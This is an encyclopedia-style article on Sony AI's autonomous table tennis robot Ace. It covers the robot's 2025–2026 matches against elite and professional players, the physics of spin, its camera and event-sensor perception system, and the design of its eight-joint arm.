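# Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace and its matches against elite and professional players

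## Table tennis as a test for robots, and what Ace is

Ace is an autonomous robot arm that plays table tennis against people. Sony AI, a research division of the Japanese electronics group Sony, began the project in 2020 and built the robot with staff in Zurich and Tokyo. Peter Dürr, who directs the Zurich office, leads the work. On 22 April 2026 the journal *Nature* published the team's study, "Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot", and featured it on the cover. Sony AI (2026) reported that Ace had won three of five matches against strong non-professional players, and called this the first time a robot had reached expert human level in a commonly played competitive sport. Ace lost to both professionals it played in the same round of matches, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026).

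The arm holds a racket and stands at one end of an ordinary competition table. It has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball, and three other optical units measure how fast it is spinning. "Autonomous" means that during a rally, computers calculate where the ball is going, choose a stroke and move the joints without a person steering the robot.

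### The game and its rules

Two players face each other across a table 2.74 m long, 1.525 m wide and 76 cm high, with a net 15.25 cm high across the middle. The plastic ball is 40 mm across and weighs 2.7 g. These figures come from Table Tennis England's *The Laws of Table Tennis* (2026), which reprints the laws of the International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF), the sport's governing body.

A rally starts with the serve. The server rests the ball on the open palm of the free hand, throws it almost straight up by at least 16 cm without giving it spin, and hits it on the way down so that it bounces first on the server's half of the table and then on the receiver's. Until the racket hits it, the ball must stay behind the end of the table, above the level of the playing surface and in the receiver's view. The players then take turns hitting the ball. Each must let it bounce once and return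 it onto the other half, or lose the point. If an otherwise correct serve touches the net, the server serves again. A return that touches the net still counts if it lands on the other half, although the net may change the ball's course.

Ace has no free hand, so it cannot follow the serve law as written and holds the ball in a cup instead. The laws allow an umpire to relax the requirements only for a player with a physical disability, so Ace's opponents and officials must be willing to accept its serve.

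The first player to reach 11 points wins a game, but from 10–10 a player must lead by two points to win. A match is the best of an odd number of games. The serve passes to the other player after every two points, or after every point from 10–10 onwards.

Sony AI refers to ITTF rules for Ace's matches, while Nature Asia names the rules of the Japanese professional league. The two descriptions are compatible because the rulebook of that league, the T.League's *規約・規程集* (2021), lists only its departures from the international and Japanese rules. Under one of these departures, the first player to reach 11 points in a regular league match wins the game, even at 11–10. Only the deciding game, which starts at 6–6, requires a two-point lead from 10–10. The results in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) include several games that ended 11–10, a score that cannot occur under ITTF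 rules.

### Spin, speed and reaction time

The rubber on a racket's striking sides grips the ball, so a player can spin the ball by brushing it instead of hitting it flat. The spin affects the ball's flight, its bounce off the table, and its rebound from the opponent's racket.

With topspin, the top of the ball turns in the direction of flight. The turning surface deflects the air around it, and the resulting force pushes the ball down towards the table, so players can hit topspin shots very hard without overshooting the table. After the bounce, the ball tends to shoot forwards, and it jumps upwards off the opponent's racket unless the opponent tilts the racket face down.

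Backspin is rotation the other way. The air pushes the ball up, so it floats. It slows down when it bounces and drops when the opponent hits it, often into the net.

A ball with sidespin turns about an upright axis, like a spinning top, and curves to the left or right. Its bounce changes little, but it springs off the opponent's racket to one side. Serves often mix sidespin with topspin or backspin, and the server tries to disguise the mixture. A receiver who reaches the ball in time but misjudges the spin can still miss the table.

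In high-level play, the ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and spin at more than 160 revolutions per second, according to Sony AI's project page, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. The ball has a radius of 2 cm, so at 160 revolutions per second the spin moves a point on its equator at 2π × 0.02 m × 160, or about 20 metres per second, which is about as fast as the ball travels.

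Spin changes how fast a ball leaves the table. If a ball travels at 20 metres per second with this much topspin, its underside moves backwards relative to its centre as fast as the centre moves forwards. The ball therefore touches the table almost without sliding, like a rolling wheel, and friction barely slows it. At 10 metres per second with the same topspin, the underside would slip backwards over the table and friction would push the ball forwards, which players call the "kick". If the 20-metre-per-second ball had the same amount of backspin instead, its underside would move forwards over the table at 40 metres per second and friction would slow the ball sharply. Balls that arrive on nearly the same path can thus leave the table at quite different speeds, and a robot that measures position but not spin cannot reliably predict the speed after the bounce.

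Players have very little time to respond to a shot. A ball that kept up a speed of 20 metres per second would cross the 2.74 m table in about 140 milliseconds. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the reaction time of elite players at roughly 230 milliseconds, in which the ball would travel 4.6 m. A player would have to stand almost 1.9 m behind the table just to start moving as the ball arrived, with no time left to swing. Real balls lose some speed to the air and at the bounce, and a shot from corner to corner has further to go, so players have slightly more time than this, but still too little to wait and see where the ball is going before they move.

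Human players therefore use the opponent's stance, swing and known habits to start moving before they can tell where the ball will go. Miu Hirano, a Japanese player with two Olympic silver medals who faced Ace in April 2026, told Sony AI that against a human she works out from one serve where the opponent will be waiting for the next.

Ace's end-to-end latency, the delay from seeing to moving, was 20.2 milliseconds in the published version. A ball at 20 metres per second moves about 0.4 m in that time. It takes 137 milliseconds to travel the length of the table, so Ace has roughly 117 milliseconds left to move the racket into place before the ball passes the end. Ace can therefore respond to the ball's flight, whereas a person has to guess it from the opponent's stroke. Ace still has to predict where the ball will be after the bounce, because its arm takes time to get there.

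### Why roboticists chose this game

Robot table tennis contests go back to 1983, when the engineer John Billingsley helped to start them. The game is attractive as a test because it combines speed with uncertainty. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said in an Associated Press report, O'Brien's *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026), that factories have long had very fast robots, but that these repeat the same path. A table tennis opponent never hits quite the same ball twice and tries to hit one that the robot cannot handle. Chess and video games also have hostile opponents, but they do not involve a physical arm that needs time to accelerate or a ball that keeps moving while the computer calculates.

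According to Nature Asia, many earlier robots played beginners or amateurs under non-standard rules, with modified equipment that limited spin and speed. Sony AI instead built a full-sized court at its Tokyo headquarters and brought in licensed umpires for the matches in the *Nature* study.

Fairness also matters in a contest between a machine and a person, because the machine could win in ways that prove little. Spranger told O'Brien that a "superhuman" table tennis robot would be easy to build, since it could suck in the ball and shoot it out faster than anyone could return it. The team wanted Ace's speed and reach to be comparable to those of a skilled athlete, so that it would have to win by playing the game. But no human player sees from nine viewpoints around the court or reacts in a fiftieth of a second, and some of what Ace does well must come from these advantages.

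### A player trained in simulation

"There's no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis," Dürr told O'Brien. A programmer would have to write down the right movement of eight joints for every combination of speed, spin and landing point. Sony AI instead used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program tries an action, receives a numerical reward based on how well the action turned out, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Over many attempts, a program rewarded for landing the ball on the far side of the table will learn to do that, using whatever motion works.

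Training improves a robot's policy, which in Ace is a neural network. The network is essentially a very long formula that turns sensor readings about the ball and the arm into movements. Training adjusts the numbers in this formula, called weights. Once training is over, the policy simply runs, many times during each flight of the ball.

Ace's policy learned to play in a simulation, a program that calculates how the ball flies, how it bounces off the table and the racket, and how the arm responds to commands. A simulated arm cannot break or hit anyone, and a computer can run through rallies much faster than they would take on a real table. However, the policy also learns any errors in the simulator's physics. If the simulated ball slows down too quickly, the policy will learn strokes that send the real ball long. Such projects therefore often fail at the step from the simulated arm to the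 real one, which researchers call simulation-to-reality transfer. Sony AI reports that Ace's policy made this step without any further training on the real robot.

Sony AI divides table tennis into skill (how to move the joints and produce power or spin), tactics (where and how hard to hit within a rally) and strategy (how to plan over a match). Peter Stone, the company's chief scientist, said that the *Nature* study concentrated on skill, that most of the reinforcement learning was at that level, and that Ace's tactics and strategy could be improved.

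### Elite players and professionals

Reports on Ace divide its opponents into elite and professional players. In the *Nature* study, an elite player is a non-professional with more than ten years of active play who trains about 20 hours a week on average. This standard is far above club level in most countries but well below that of the world's best players.

A professional player is someone who plays in a Japanese professional league or holds a current or recent world ranking. The two professionals in the study, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, qualified through the league. For its 2026 matches, Sony AI used the rankings. The significance of a win over a professional depends heavily on the opponent, because the 2026 opponents' best-ever world rankings went from 5th to 296th, on separate lists for women and men.

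### From juggling to match play

Ace was one of the first projects at Sony AI. "There was nobody. There was no office," Spranger recalled in Sony AI's account. Dürr was the first person he recruited for the project. The robot began by juggling a ball, then moved on to cooperative rallies, in which a person helps keep the ball going by sending balls the robot can reach. A robot can look competent in these rallies with a narrow range of strokes. The team then had Ace compete against stronger and stronger players, who looked for balls it could not return.

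The early human partners wore helmets, pads and glasses because the robot was fast and unproven. The team removed some of this equipment as it validated the robot and obtained safety certification. Victas, a Japanese maker of table tennis equipment, recruited players and helped collect and analyse data.

Playing strong opponents helped the researchers both measure Ace's progress and improve its training. Training can prepare a policy only for the kinds of shot it includes, and the researchers needed real matches to learn what better players' shots look like. Sony AI describes a cycle in which Ace plays people, the team adds their shots to the training data, and the retrained robot plays someone better. The *Nature* study covers one stage of that cycle, which the team had continued by the time the study appeared.

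The main dates up to publication are these:

- 1 April 2020: Sony founds Sony AI, and work on the robot begins in the same year.
- Late 2023: Yamato Kawamata, a table tennis coach, starts to play against Ace. He has continued to do so since.
- April 2025: Ace plays the five elite players and two professionals whose matches the *Nature* study reports.
- December 2025: with the manuscript already submitted, the team holds a further tournament against elite and professional players.
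- 17 February to 21 April 2026: an improved Ace plays eight professionals, some of them in internal assessments without outside umpires.
- 22 April 2026: *Nature* publishes the study, one day after the match against Hirano and a year after the matches it describes.

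## How Ace sees the ball and measures its spin

Ace's policy needs the ball's position, velocity and spin before each stroke. Frame cameras, which record whole images at fixed intervals, provide the position, and the computers calculate velocity from successive positions. Ace measures spin with event-based sensors, whose pixels record only changes in brightness.

Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* lists 12 sensors: nine frame cameras (with Sony's IMX273 image sensor) and three event-based sensors (Sony's IMX636). Some press reports, such as Jacobs's *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans can see*, mention only the nine cameras, while eWeek's *Sony's Ping-Pong Robot 'Ace' Is Beating Elite Human Players* also includes the three event-based sensors. Both articles describe the same robot, so any argument that its equipment gives it an unfair advantage over two human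 eyes should count all 12 sensors.

### Locating the ball

The nine frame cameras take pictures at the same instant, 200 times a second. *1000 Rallies* (Kreiser, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ace's software picks out the ball by its orange colour. This is quick, but it only works with orange balls.

One picture gives the direction of the ball but not a precise distance, because the ball could be anywhere along a line from the lens. A second camera in a known position gives a second line, and the ball is where the two lines cross, a method called triangulation. Small errors usually keep the lines from meeting exactly, so the computer calculates the point that best fits all of them. Two cameras are enough in principle, but a player's body or the robot's arm can block a camera's view. With nine cameras, others usually still have the ball in view.

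Hu, Schilling and colleagues (2026) report in *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* that the position measurements are accurate to about 3 mm, less than a tenth of the ball's diameter. The cameras achieve this across a space 14 m long, 7 m wide and 5 m high.

A ball at 20 metres per second moves 10 cm between one picture and the next. If two successive positions were each wrong by 3 mm in opposite directions, the speed calculated from them would be wrong by 6 mm in 5 milliseconds, or 1.2 metres per second. The software therefore estimates velocity from several positions. The ball's flight between two players often lasts less than a quarter of a second, according to *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026). In that time, each camera takes fewer than 50 pictures.

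Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* reports that the nine cameras also track the opponent and their racket. Sony AI's press release mentions only the ball's position.

### Why ordinary pictures do not settle the spin

Spin makes the ball curve, so a computer could infer spin from the ball's path, but the curve is slight at first. If spin pushed the ball sideways as hard as gravity pulls it down, the path would bend by only about 3 mm in the first 25 milliseconds, which is no more than the error of the position measurements. The computer would also need an accurate model of how air affects the ball.

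The other approach is to watch the ball's surface. The only mark to track on a competition ball is its printed logo. In a wide-angle picture, the whole ball is only a few pixels across. The ball also blurs, because at 20 metres per second it moves half its diameter during a one-millisecond exposure.

At Ace's frame rate of 200 pictures a second, even perfectly sharp pictures would leave the spin ambiguous. A ball with topspin of 150 revolutions per second (9,000 per minute), which is close to the most that players produce, makes three quarters of a turn in the 5 milliseconds between two pictures. The logo then appears exactly where it would if the ball had made a quarter turn the other way, so the pictures fit both topspin at 150 revolutions per second and backspin at 50. Further pictures at the same interval don't resolve the ambiguity. The logo alone shows the direction of spin only if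 the ball makes less than half a turn between pictures, which at this frame rate means spins below 100 revolutions per second.

Sony AI says that Ace measures spin up to 700 times a second. At that rate, a ball spinning at about 150 revolutions per second turns only about 77 degrees between readings, well short of half a turn.

A faster frame camera would also reduce the ambiguity, but it produces more data. *Table tennis ball spin estimation with an event camera* (Gossard, Krismer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier frame-based system that ran at 380 frames a second. To reach that rate, its builders had to cut the height of each frame from 1,200 pixels to 400, so the ball left the frame sooner and the camera had less chance of capturing the logo.

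### How an event-based pixel works

Each pixel of an event-based sensor independently compares the current brightness with the brightness at the time of its last report. When the difference passes a set threshold, the pixel sends a short message, called an event, with its horizontal and vertical position, the time, and whether the brightness rose or fell. The comparison is logarithmic, so the pixel responds to a given percentage change in brightness rather than a given absolute change.

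A pixel facing an unchanging background sends almost no events. When the dark edge of a logo passes across a white ball, the pixels along that edge send events one after another. The sensor produces a stream of timed points that trace the edge's movement, without the gaps that separate pictures would leave.

Prophesee, the French company that developed the IMX636 with Sony, lists a resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels and a pixel delay of less than 100 microseconds in bright light. A ball spinning at 150 revolutions per second turns about 5 degrees in 100 microseconds. In very dim light the delay can approach a millisecond, and in that time the same ball would turn about 54 degrees.

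An event-based sensor cannot distinguish between kinds of movement. If it stays still while a ball flies past, both the ball's outline and its logo trigger events, and the flight obscures the spin. Ace therefore keeps the sensor's view on the ball.

### Following the ball with mirrors

Each of the three event-based sensors is part of a gaze control system. Two small motorised mirrors direct its view, one from side to side and the other up and down. The light then passes through a telephoto lens to the sensor. A lightweight mirror can turn much faster than a whole camera. Hu and colleagues report that a mirror makes a small movement in 400 microseconds. The mirrors can also keep turning at 142.5 radians per second. A mirror deflects the line of sight by twice the angle it turns, so this speed is enough to follow an object 3 metres away moving at 855 metres per second, far faster than any ball.

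The telephoto lens gives the sensor a field of view of only about 1.8 degrees. At a distance of 3 m, this covers a patch about 9 cm wide, and the ball's image is about 135 pixels across. In the fixed, wide-angle event cameras that Kreiser and colleagues used, the ball would be about 11 pixels across at the same distance. High magnification makes the zone of sharp focus shallow, so the telephoto unit includes an electrically controlled liquid lens that refocuses in about 3 milliseconds as the ball approaches or recedes.

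The software aims the mirrors at the ball's predicted position because position measurements arrive late. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the delay was 7.5 milliseconds. A ball at 20 metres per second moves 15 cm in that time, so mirrors aimed at its last measured position would miss it entirely. The software calculates the ball's current position using a model of gravity, air resistance and the force from spin. A neural network then locates the ball in the event-based sensor's view, and the software adjusts the aim to bring it back to the centre. If the ball is not in view, the software starts again from new frame-camera positions.

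The software has to start a new trajectory when a racket hits the ball. When the ball bounces on the table, the software can continue the same trajectory, because it can calculate the rebound from the ball's speed and spin. The spin readings therefore help the mirrors keep the ball in view, which allows further spin readings.

With this combination, following the ball does not require very precise positions. Hu and colleagues found that a simple pair of cameras 30 cm apart was enough to guide the mirrors at distances of 3 m to 20 m.

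### From events to spin

The mirrors cancel most of the ball's flight, so the remaining events come mainly from its rotation. Hu and colleagues developed a slow, accurate method for analysing recordings and a fast one for use during play.

The slow method tries out possible spins and checks which one best explains the events. It begins by placing each event on a sphere that represents the ball. If the ball's image has its centre at (cx, cy) and a radius of r pixels, an event at pixel (u, v) has these coordinates on a sphere of radius 1:

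x = (u − cx) / r, y = (v − cy) / r, z = −√(1 − x² − y²)

For a candidate spin ω, the computer turns each point p back by the amount that the ball would have rotated in the time Δt since a chosen reference moment:

p′ = R(−ω Δt) p

Here R is a rotation. If the candidate spin is right, events from the same part of the logo land on the same spot, and a map of the sphere shows sharp, dense marks; otherwise, the events smear out. The computer measures sharpness by the variance of the number of events across the map and chooses the spin with the highest variance, an approach called contrast maximisation. Earlier versions used a flat map, on which events from different parts of the ball could overlap and make the map look sharp for a wrong spin.

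The slow method takes about 37 milliseconds on average to estimate the spin, and a fast ball travels more than 70 cm in that time. The fast method replaces most of the search with a neural network, which uses the last 15 milliseconds of events to estimate the spin and how uncertain that estimate is. Hu and colleagues trained the network on 2,233 recorded shots, using the slow method's estimates as the training targets.

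The training data included few very fast spins, and the network tended to underestimate them. A graphics processor therefore takes the axis of rotation from the network and tests many possible rates at once. If one gives a sharper map than the network's estimate, the system uses that rate. It then averages up to 45 recent estimates, giving more weight to those with low uncertainty, and starts over whenever the ball hits something. With three gaze control systems around the table, the software can use the view with the lowest uncertainty.

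Hu and colleagues report 750 readings a second, slightly more than the 700 in Sony AI's April 2026 account. These figures describe how often the system updates its estimate. eWeek confuses this rate with the ball's motion when it refers to a logo "moving at 700 Hz". A ball spinning 700 times a second would make 42,000 turns a minute, more than four times the rate players reach.

Successive readings also overlap. At 750 readings a second, they are 1.3 milliseconds apart, but each draws on 15 milliseconds of events, so it shares most of them with the reading before. A ball spinning at 150 revolutions per second turns two and a quarter times in those 15 milliseconds. The 77-degree calculation shows why frequent observation helps, but the timing of individual events allows the system to follow the logo through those turns.

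### How accurate the spin readings are

Testing a spin sensor is difficult because attaching an instrument to a ball changes how it flies. To get a reference for the true spin, researchers can instead mount the ball on a motor that turns at a known rate, or draw a pattern of dots on the ball and work out its orientation from pictures taken in flight.

Gossard and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, with funding from Sony AI, published the first method for measuring table tennis spin with an event camera. They fixed the camera about 2 m above the table and calculated the spin from how fast the edges of the logo moved across the ball. The comparison table lists their fixed-camera result alongside Hu and colleagues' results for the gaze control system.

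| Test | Reference for the true spin | Average error in spin rate | Average error in spin axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed event camera, 20 balls from a throwing machine | Dots on the ball | 10.7 revolutions per second | 32.9° |
| Gaze control, slow method, balls on a motor | Motor speed and a marker on its axis | 1.2% | 1.5° |
| Gaze control, slow method, 30 balls from a throwing machine | Dots on the ball | 2.1% | 5.4° |
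| Gaze control, fast method, throwing-machine and match recordings | The slow method | 8.8% | 6.4° |

In 2024, tests by Gossard and colleagues showed no clear advantage for the event camera. A frame-based method tested on the same 20 balls had slightly smaller average errors, at 8.8 revolutions per second and 26.6 degrees. The balls flew at roughly 4 to 9 metres per second, much slower than hard shots in a match. The method also depended on the thickness of the line printed on the ball. It worked on a flying ball with a 1.4 mm line but not with a 0.8 mm line.

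Hu and colleagues put a fixed event camera next to a gaze control system and recorded the same 30 shots with both. With the fixed camera, the Tübingen method had an average axis error of 88.7 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected from picking an axis at random, because it was measuring the ball's flight instead of its spin. The throwing machine gave faster balls more spin, so the method's error in spin rate happened to be only 18.8%. Even with the gaze control system's recordings, the Tübingen method had an axis error of 75.6 degrees, so Sony's improvement came from the new calculation as well as the moving mirrors. Hu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and adapted the Tübingen method for it, so it is not an independent test.

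Spin readings from a dotted ball also contain errors. *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (Bi, Conti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they are wrong by about 5% on average in its own camera setup. An error of 2.1% measured against such dots therefore shows that the two methods agree closely, but does not establish that either is within 2.1% of the true spin.

The fast method's figures matter most for Ace but need the most caution. The 8.8% and 6.4 degrees are differences from the slow method's estimates, so they exclude any error the two methods share. They also cover only the half of the network's estimates with the highest confidence. Errors were larger in the other half, and they grew with the rate of spin.

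At 150 revolutions per second, an error of 8.8% is about 13 revolutions per second, which puts the estimated speed of the ball's surface off by about 1.7 metres per second. If a topspin ball grips the table fully at the bounce, about two fifths of this error carries over to its predicted forward speed. A tenth of a second later, the ball would be about 7 cm from its predicted position. Ace can correct much of this error before it swings, because the cameras keep measuring the ball after the bounce. It can't correct the error once the ball meets the racket, and a wrong spin reading then sends the return off course.

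Spin measurement fails most often because the ball's logo is hidden. Hu and colleagues examined 2,642 ball flights from seven elite matches and found that in about 58 of them (2.2%), the logo was out of sight for more than half of the flight. They did not count how many of these balls Ace failed to return.

### Perception latency and end-to-end latency

Sony AI reports a perception latency of 10.2 milliseconds for the published version of Ace. This is the time between light reaching the cameras and the system estimating the ball's state, and it is about half of the 20.2-millisecond end-to-end latency. In the other 10 milliseconds, the policy calculates a command and the arm begins to respond.

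Sony AI says elite players take 230 milliseconds from seeing to moving. The comparable figure for Ace is 20.2 milliseconds, which makes it about 11 times as fast. Dividing 230 by 10.2 gives about 22 times, but 10.2 milliseconds covers only the first half of the robot's response. Neither ratio accounts for the swing itself or the head start that players gain by anticipating a shot.

By June 2026, Sony AI had reduced the latency of ball detection from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. If the rest of the system took as long as before, the end-to-end latency would fall to between 18 and 19 milliseconds, and a ball moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 3 cm less before Ace responded. Hu and colleagues give a still lower latency of 7.5 milliseconds for position measurements, perhaps because they used a different version or started timing at a different point.

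Spin readings have a latency of 3 milliseconds, but a reading based entirely on the spin of a new shot can arrive only about 18 milliseconds after the hit. This is because the network works with 15 milliseconds of events, and immediately after a hit most of these still come from the previous shot. In 18 milliseconds, a fast ball travels 36 cm, about an eighth of the length of the table.

### Could event cameras replace the frame cameras?

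Other researchers have built systems that find the ball's position with event cameras alone. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning* (2026) argues that frame-based systems introduce substantial delay and use computing power to process redundant data.

In *An Event-Based Perception Pipeline for a Table Tennis Robot*, Ziegler, Gossard and colleagues (2025) used two fixed event cameras at Tübingen, again with some funding from Sony AI. Their software updated the ball's position about 4,136 times a second, against 149 for a frame-based system, with almost the same error in the image (1.34 pixels against 1.32). The more frequent updates also reduced the uncertainty that the prediction program calculated for the ball's speed and spin, but the researchers had no measurements of the true speed and spin to check this against. They fired balls at about 4 metres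 per second past a still background and had not yet connected the cameras to a robot.

Kreiser and colleagues at Sony AI tested such methods in more realistic conditions. They recorded about 1,200 rallies between players from amateur to elite level, over five hours of play. The ball reached 26 metres per second. The Tübingen software failed to find the ball in 64% of the trajectories, because moving players also trigger events. When it found the ball, its average error rose to 3.03 pixels.

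For the same recordings, Kreiser and colleagues trained a neural network that finds the ball and estimates its velocity from a single 5-millisecond batch of events. With three cameras it ran 400 times a second, and its average error was 0.75 pixels, or about 8 mm in space. Including the velocity estimate reduced the error in the predicted bounce point from 12.1 cm to 7.7 cm. Updating more than 400 times a second brought little further improvement, so the Tübingen system's much higher rate would probably not have helped much.

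Frame cameras still gave better predictions, missing the bounce by only 1.8 cm, although this comparison favours them because they also supplied the reference positions. The event-based system had a delay of up to 12.5 milliseconds, compared with 10.2 for Ace. Its pixels respond in microseconds, but the computers need several milliseconds to collect and process the events, and transferring data from the camera over a USB cable took up to 6 milliseconds of the delay. For now, Ace's use of frame cameras for position and event-based sensors for spin seems well founded.

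Kreiser and colleagues also connected their system to an industrial robot arm. The arm returned all 35 balls from a machine that fired them at a fixed speed and direction, but only 75% of balls in rallies with people. No ball exceeded 6.5 metres per second in their recordings of play with the robot. The tests show that event cameras can guide a robot through a rally, but not whether they can do so at the speed of Ace's matches.

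Between the April 2025 matches and those of early 2026, Sony AI made ball detection faster but left much of the rest of the perception system unchanged. In the same period it fitted stronger motors, enlarged the policy network, improved the simulator and developed new serves. With so many changes at once, the later results cannot show how much the 1.5 milliseconds contributed. But Ace went on to beat ranked professionals with largely the same cameras and mirrors, which suggests that sensing was not the main reason it lost to two professionals in April 2025.

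## The eight-joint arm

Once Ace has measured the ball's position and spin, it has a fraction of a second to bring its racket to the right place at the right angle and speed. Its arm is mounted on a base with two slides at right angles, which carry it forwards and backwards and from side to side. Six rotating joints, which Mukai and colleagues number J1 to J6 from the base outwards, swing the racket. The holder at the end of the arm takes any standard ITTF-approved racket and has a small cup for the ball.

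### Why eight joints

A degree of freedom is one independent way a machine can move. A drawer has one, because it only slides in and out, and so does a door, because it only turns on its hinges. Ace's arm has eight, one for each joint.

Placing the centre of a racket takes three degrees of freedom: forwards, sideways and up. Angling its face takes two more, one to tilt it up or down and one to turn it left or right. A sixth would rotate the racket in the plane of its face, like the hand of a clock, but the ball meets the same rubber whichever way the handle points, so five are enough.

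Peter Dürr told Reuters that competitive shots require at least eight joints, the last three of which control the shot's speed and strength (Dunham, 2026). This minimum is more a design rule than a geometric requirement, because five well-placed joints could also move the racket in any direction as it passed through a given position and angle. However, a five-joint arm would have very few postures available, and in some of these the racket would move slowly even with the joints turning at full speed. With eight joints, Ace can reach the same position and angle in many postures, including some that allow a fast swing. A person does something similar by stepping away from a ball that comes too close to the body.

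Most of the racket's speed comes from J3, J4 and J5. Their axes are parallel, so all three swing the racket in the same plane and their speeds add up. J1 and J2 turn this plane to face the shot, and J6 adjusts the racket's tilt.

### Reach and racket speed

To decide how far the racket had to reach, Mukai and colleagues used motion capture to record the strokes of two players with university league experience. They chose an area 3.6 m long and 3.6 m wide, and a height range from 0.3 m below the tabletop to 0.9 m above it. The area covers Ace's half of the table and extends about 2.2 m behind the table. Part of the base overhangs the table, so the racket can reach the net without a longer and heavier arm.

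The team aimed for a speed of 20 metres per second at the centre of the racket, which matches elite players' smashes, and one full swing every 0.8 seconds. In a test of repeated full swings at that pace, the racket reached 22 metres per second. The team also timed two players from a Japanese professional league during match rallies. Each hit the ball every 1.01 seconds on average, but the shortest interval was 0.67 seconds, less time than Ace had for each swing in the test.

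The robot in Tokyo, which played the professionals, has two slides. Sony AI's Zurich office has too little room for the full court, so the team there uses a base with one slide and one extra rotating joint. This base can move the racket faster, but it needs more torque for the same motion.

### Why Sony AI built its own arm

The main difficulty for the arm is moving the racket fast enough over a large area. The racket weighs only about 180 g, far less than many factory arms lift, but according to Mukai and colleagues, no industrial robot on sale has the acceleration, speed and reach to compete with professionals. They do not compare particular models, but they describe experiments in which an industrial robot's motors ran out of torque because of air resistance on the racket, and the robot shut down with an alarm. In their simulation, the air resistance at 20 metres per second was 5.8 newtons,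 more than three times the racket's weight.

Dürr told Sony AI that earlier projects often combined high-quality cameras with off-the-shelf robots and did little to optimise the robots. Sony AI built its own arm, so it could choose the shape of each link and the size of each motor.

### Low mass and high stiffness

Torque is the turning effect of a force, and a joint's motor has to supply enough of it to accelerate everything further out along the arm. If gravity, friction and air resistance are left aside, the relation is:

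τ = I α, so α = τ / I

Here τ is the torque, α is the angular acceleration, and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the arm is to turn. Each small piece of the arm adds its mass times the square of its distance from the joint:

I = Σ m r²

A lighter link has a smaller moment of inertia, so the same torque accelerates it faster. If the moment of inertia falls by 20%, the acceleration rises by 25%, and a swing from rest through a given angle takes about 11% less time.

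Weight near the racket makes the arm especially hard to accelerate, because a mass's resistance to rotation grows with the square of its distance from the joint. Removing 0.24 kg at 0.8 m from a joint helps that joint as much as removing 0.96 kg at 0.4 m. The designers therefore placed the motors close to the axes of rotation where possible and used toothed belts to connect them to the gears.

Thin, light links also tend to bend and vibrate. A link behaves roughly like a weight on a spring, with a natural frequency of:

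f = (1 / 2π) √(k / m)

Here k is the stiffness and m is the mass. Removing the wrong material reduces the stiffness more than the mass, so the link vibrates more slowly and usually more widely. Even small movements at the moment of contact can change where the ball lands. Mukai and colleagues estimated that for a shot from 2 m behind the net, an error of 0.003 radians (less than a fifth of a degree) could shift the landing point by 10 cm.

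### Removing material that carries little load

The team lightened the parts with topology optimisation, in which software searches for the lightest shape that meets set requirements. The engineers first calculated the loads on each part in the arm's worst positions, at its highest speeds and accelerations. They marked the surfaces that had to stay unchanged because they connect to other parts. The software then reduced the mass while keeping the natural frequency above a chosen limit.

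The engineers redrew the resulting shapes with walls thick enough for 3D printing, then checked their stiffness, peak stress and resistance to fatigue. They made the links from Scalmalloy, a strong aluminium alloy, by melting metal powder with a laser, one thin layer at a time.

| Part | Mass before | Mass after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 4 of the arm | 0.84 kg | 0.60 kg | 29% |
| Link 3 of the arm | 2.27 kg | 1.70 kg | 25% |
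| Overhanging part of the base | 6.16 kg | 4.30 kg | 30% |
| Pedestal of the base | 6.23 kg | 4.00 kg | 36% |

The version of Ace in the *Nature* study already had lighter links. For the 2026 matches, the team also optimised the two base parts. This removed 4.09 kg, which Sony AI reported in June 2026 as "over 4 kg".

The base accounts for most of the weight saved, but probably not for most of the gain in the swing. Its two parts support J1, so none of the rotating joints has to turn them. Their lower mass mainly helps the slides, whose motors never needed more than about half of their available torque in the team's analysis of strokes from matches against elite players.

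### Stronger motors in J1 and J2

The other hardware change for 2026 was to fit J1 and J2 with motors one size larger. A larger motor supplies more torque, but it weighs more and its rotor is harder to turn. J2 has an 80:1 gear, so the motor turns 80 times for each turn of the joint. At the joint, this multiplies the rotor's moment of inertia by 80², or 6,400, so a motor that is too large can use much of its extra torque accelerating its rotor.

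To find the best size, Mukai and colleagues took joint movements recorded in games against elite players and calculated the torque that different motors and gearboxes would need to repeat them. They compared the results by torque margin, the share of the available torque that remains unused:

margin = (1 − |τ| / τmax) × 100%

The maximum torque τmax falls as a motor speeds up, because a spinning motor also generates a voltage that opposes the supply.

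With the original motor, J2's torque margin fell as low as 5.7%, meaning the motor was using about 94% of its available torque. With the larger motor, the calculated minimum was 53.5%. For J1, the minimum rose from 26% to 38%. These calculations also assumed lighter plastic gears in J6, which the team rejected because they might wear out, but measurements from matches before and after the change confirmed that the larger motor gave J2 much more torque in reserve.

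Sony AI reports that J2 could then accelerate significantly faster and that Ace could play more aggressive shots and produce more spin. It gives no figure for the acceleration. The team also retrained the policy for the 2026 matches, so it is unclear how much of the extra spin came from the motors.

The serves also benefited from a software change. Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm*, report that the joints still had torque to spare during serves, so the team raised the limits on their acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). The new serves had more speed and spin.

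Any further increase in speed may depend on J3 and J4. In the original design, their motors and gearboxes all had minimum margins below 10%. Plastic gears, which the team did not fit, would have raised the calculated margins to only 11% to 16%.

### A thousand commands a second

A control computer sends each motor a new target position every millisecond. The eight joints have nine motors, because two together drive one of the slides. A shared clock keeps the motors synchronised to within a microsecond. At 22 metres per second, the racket moves 2.2 cm between commands.

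The arm receives a thousand commands a second, which makes its movement smooth and precise. The frame cameras take a picture every 5 milliseconds, so the arm receives five commands for each new set of pictures that Ace uses to locate the ball.

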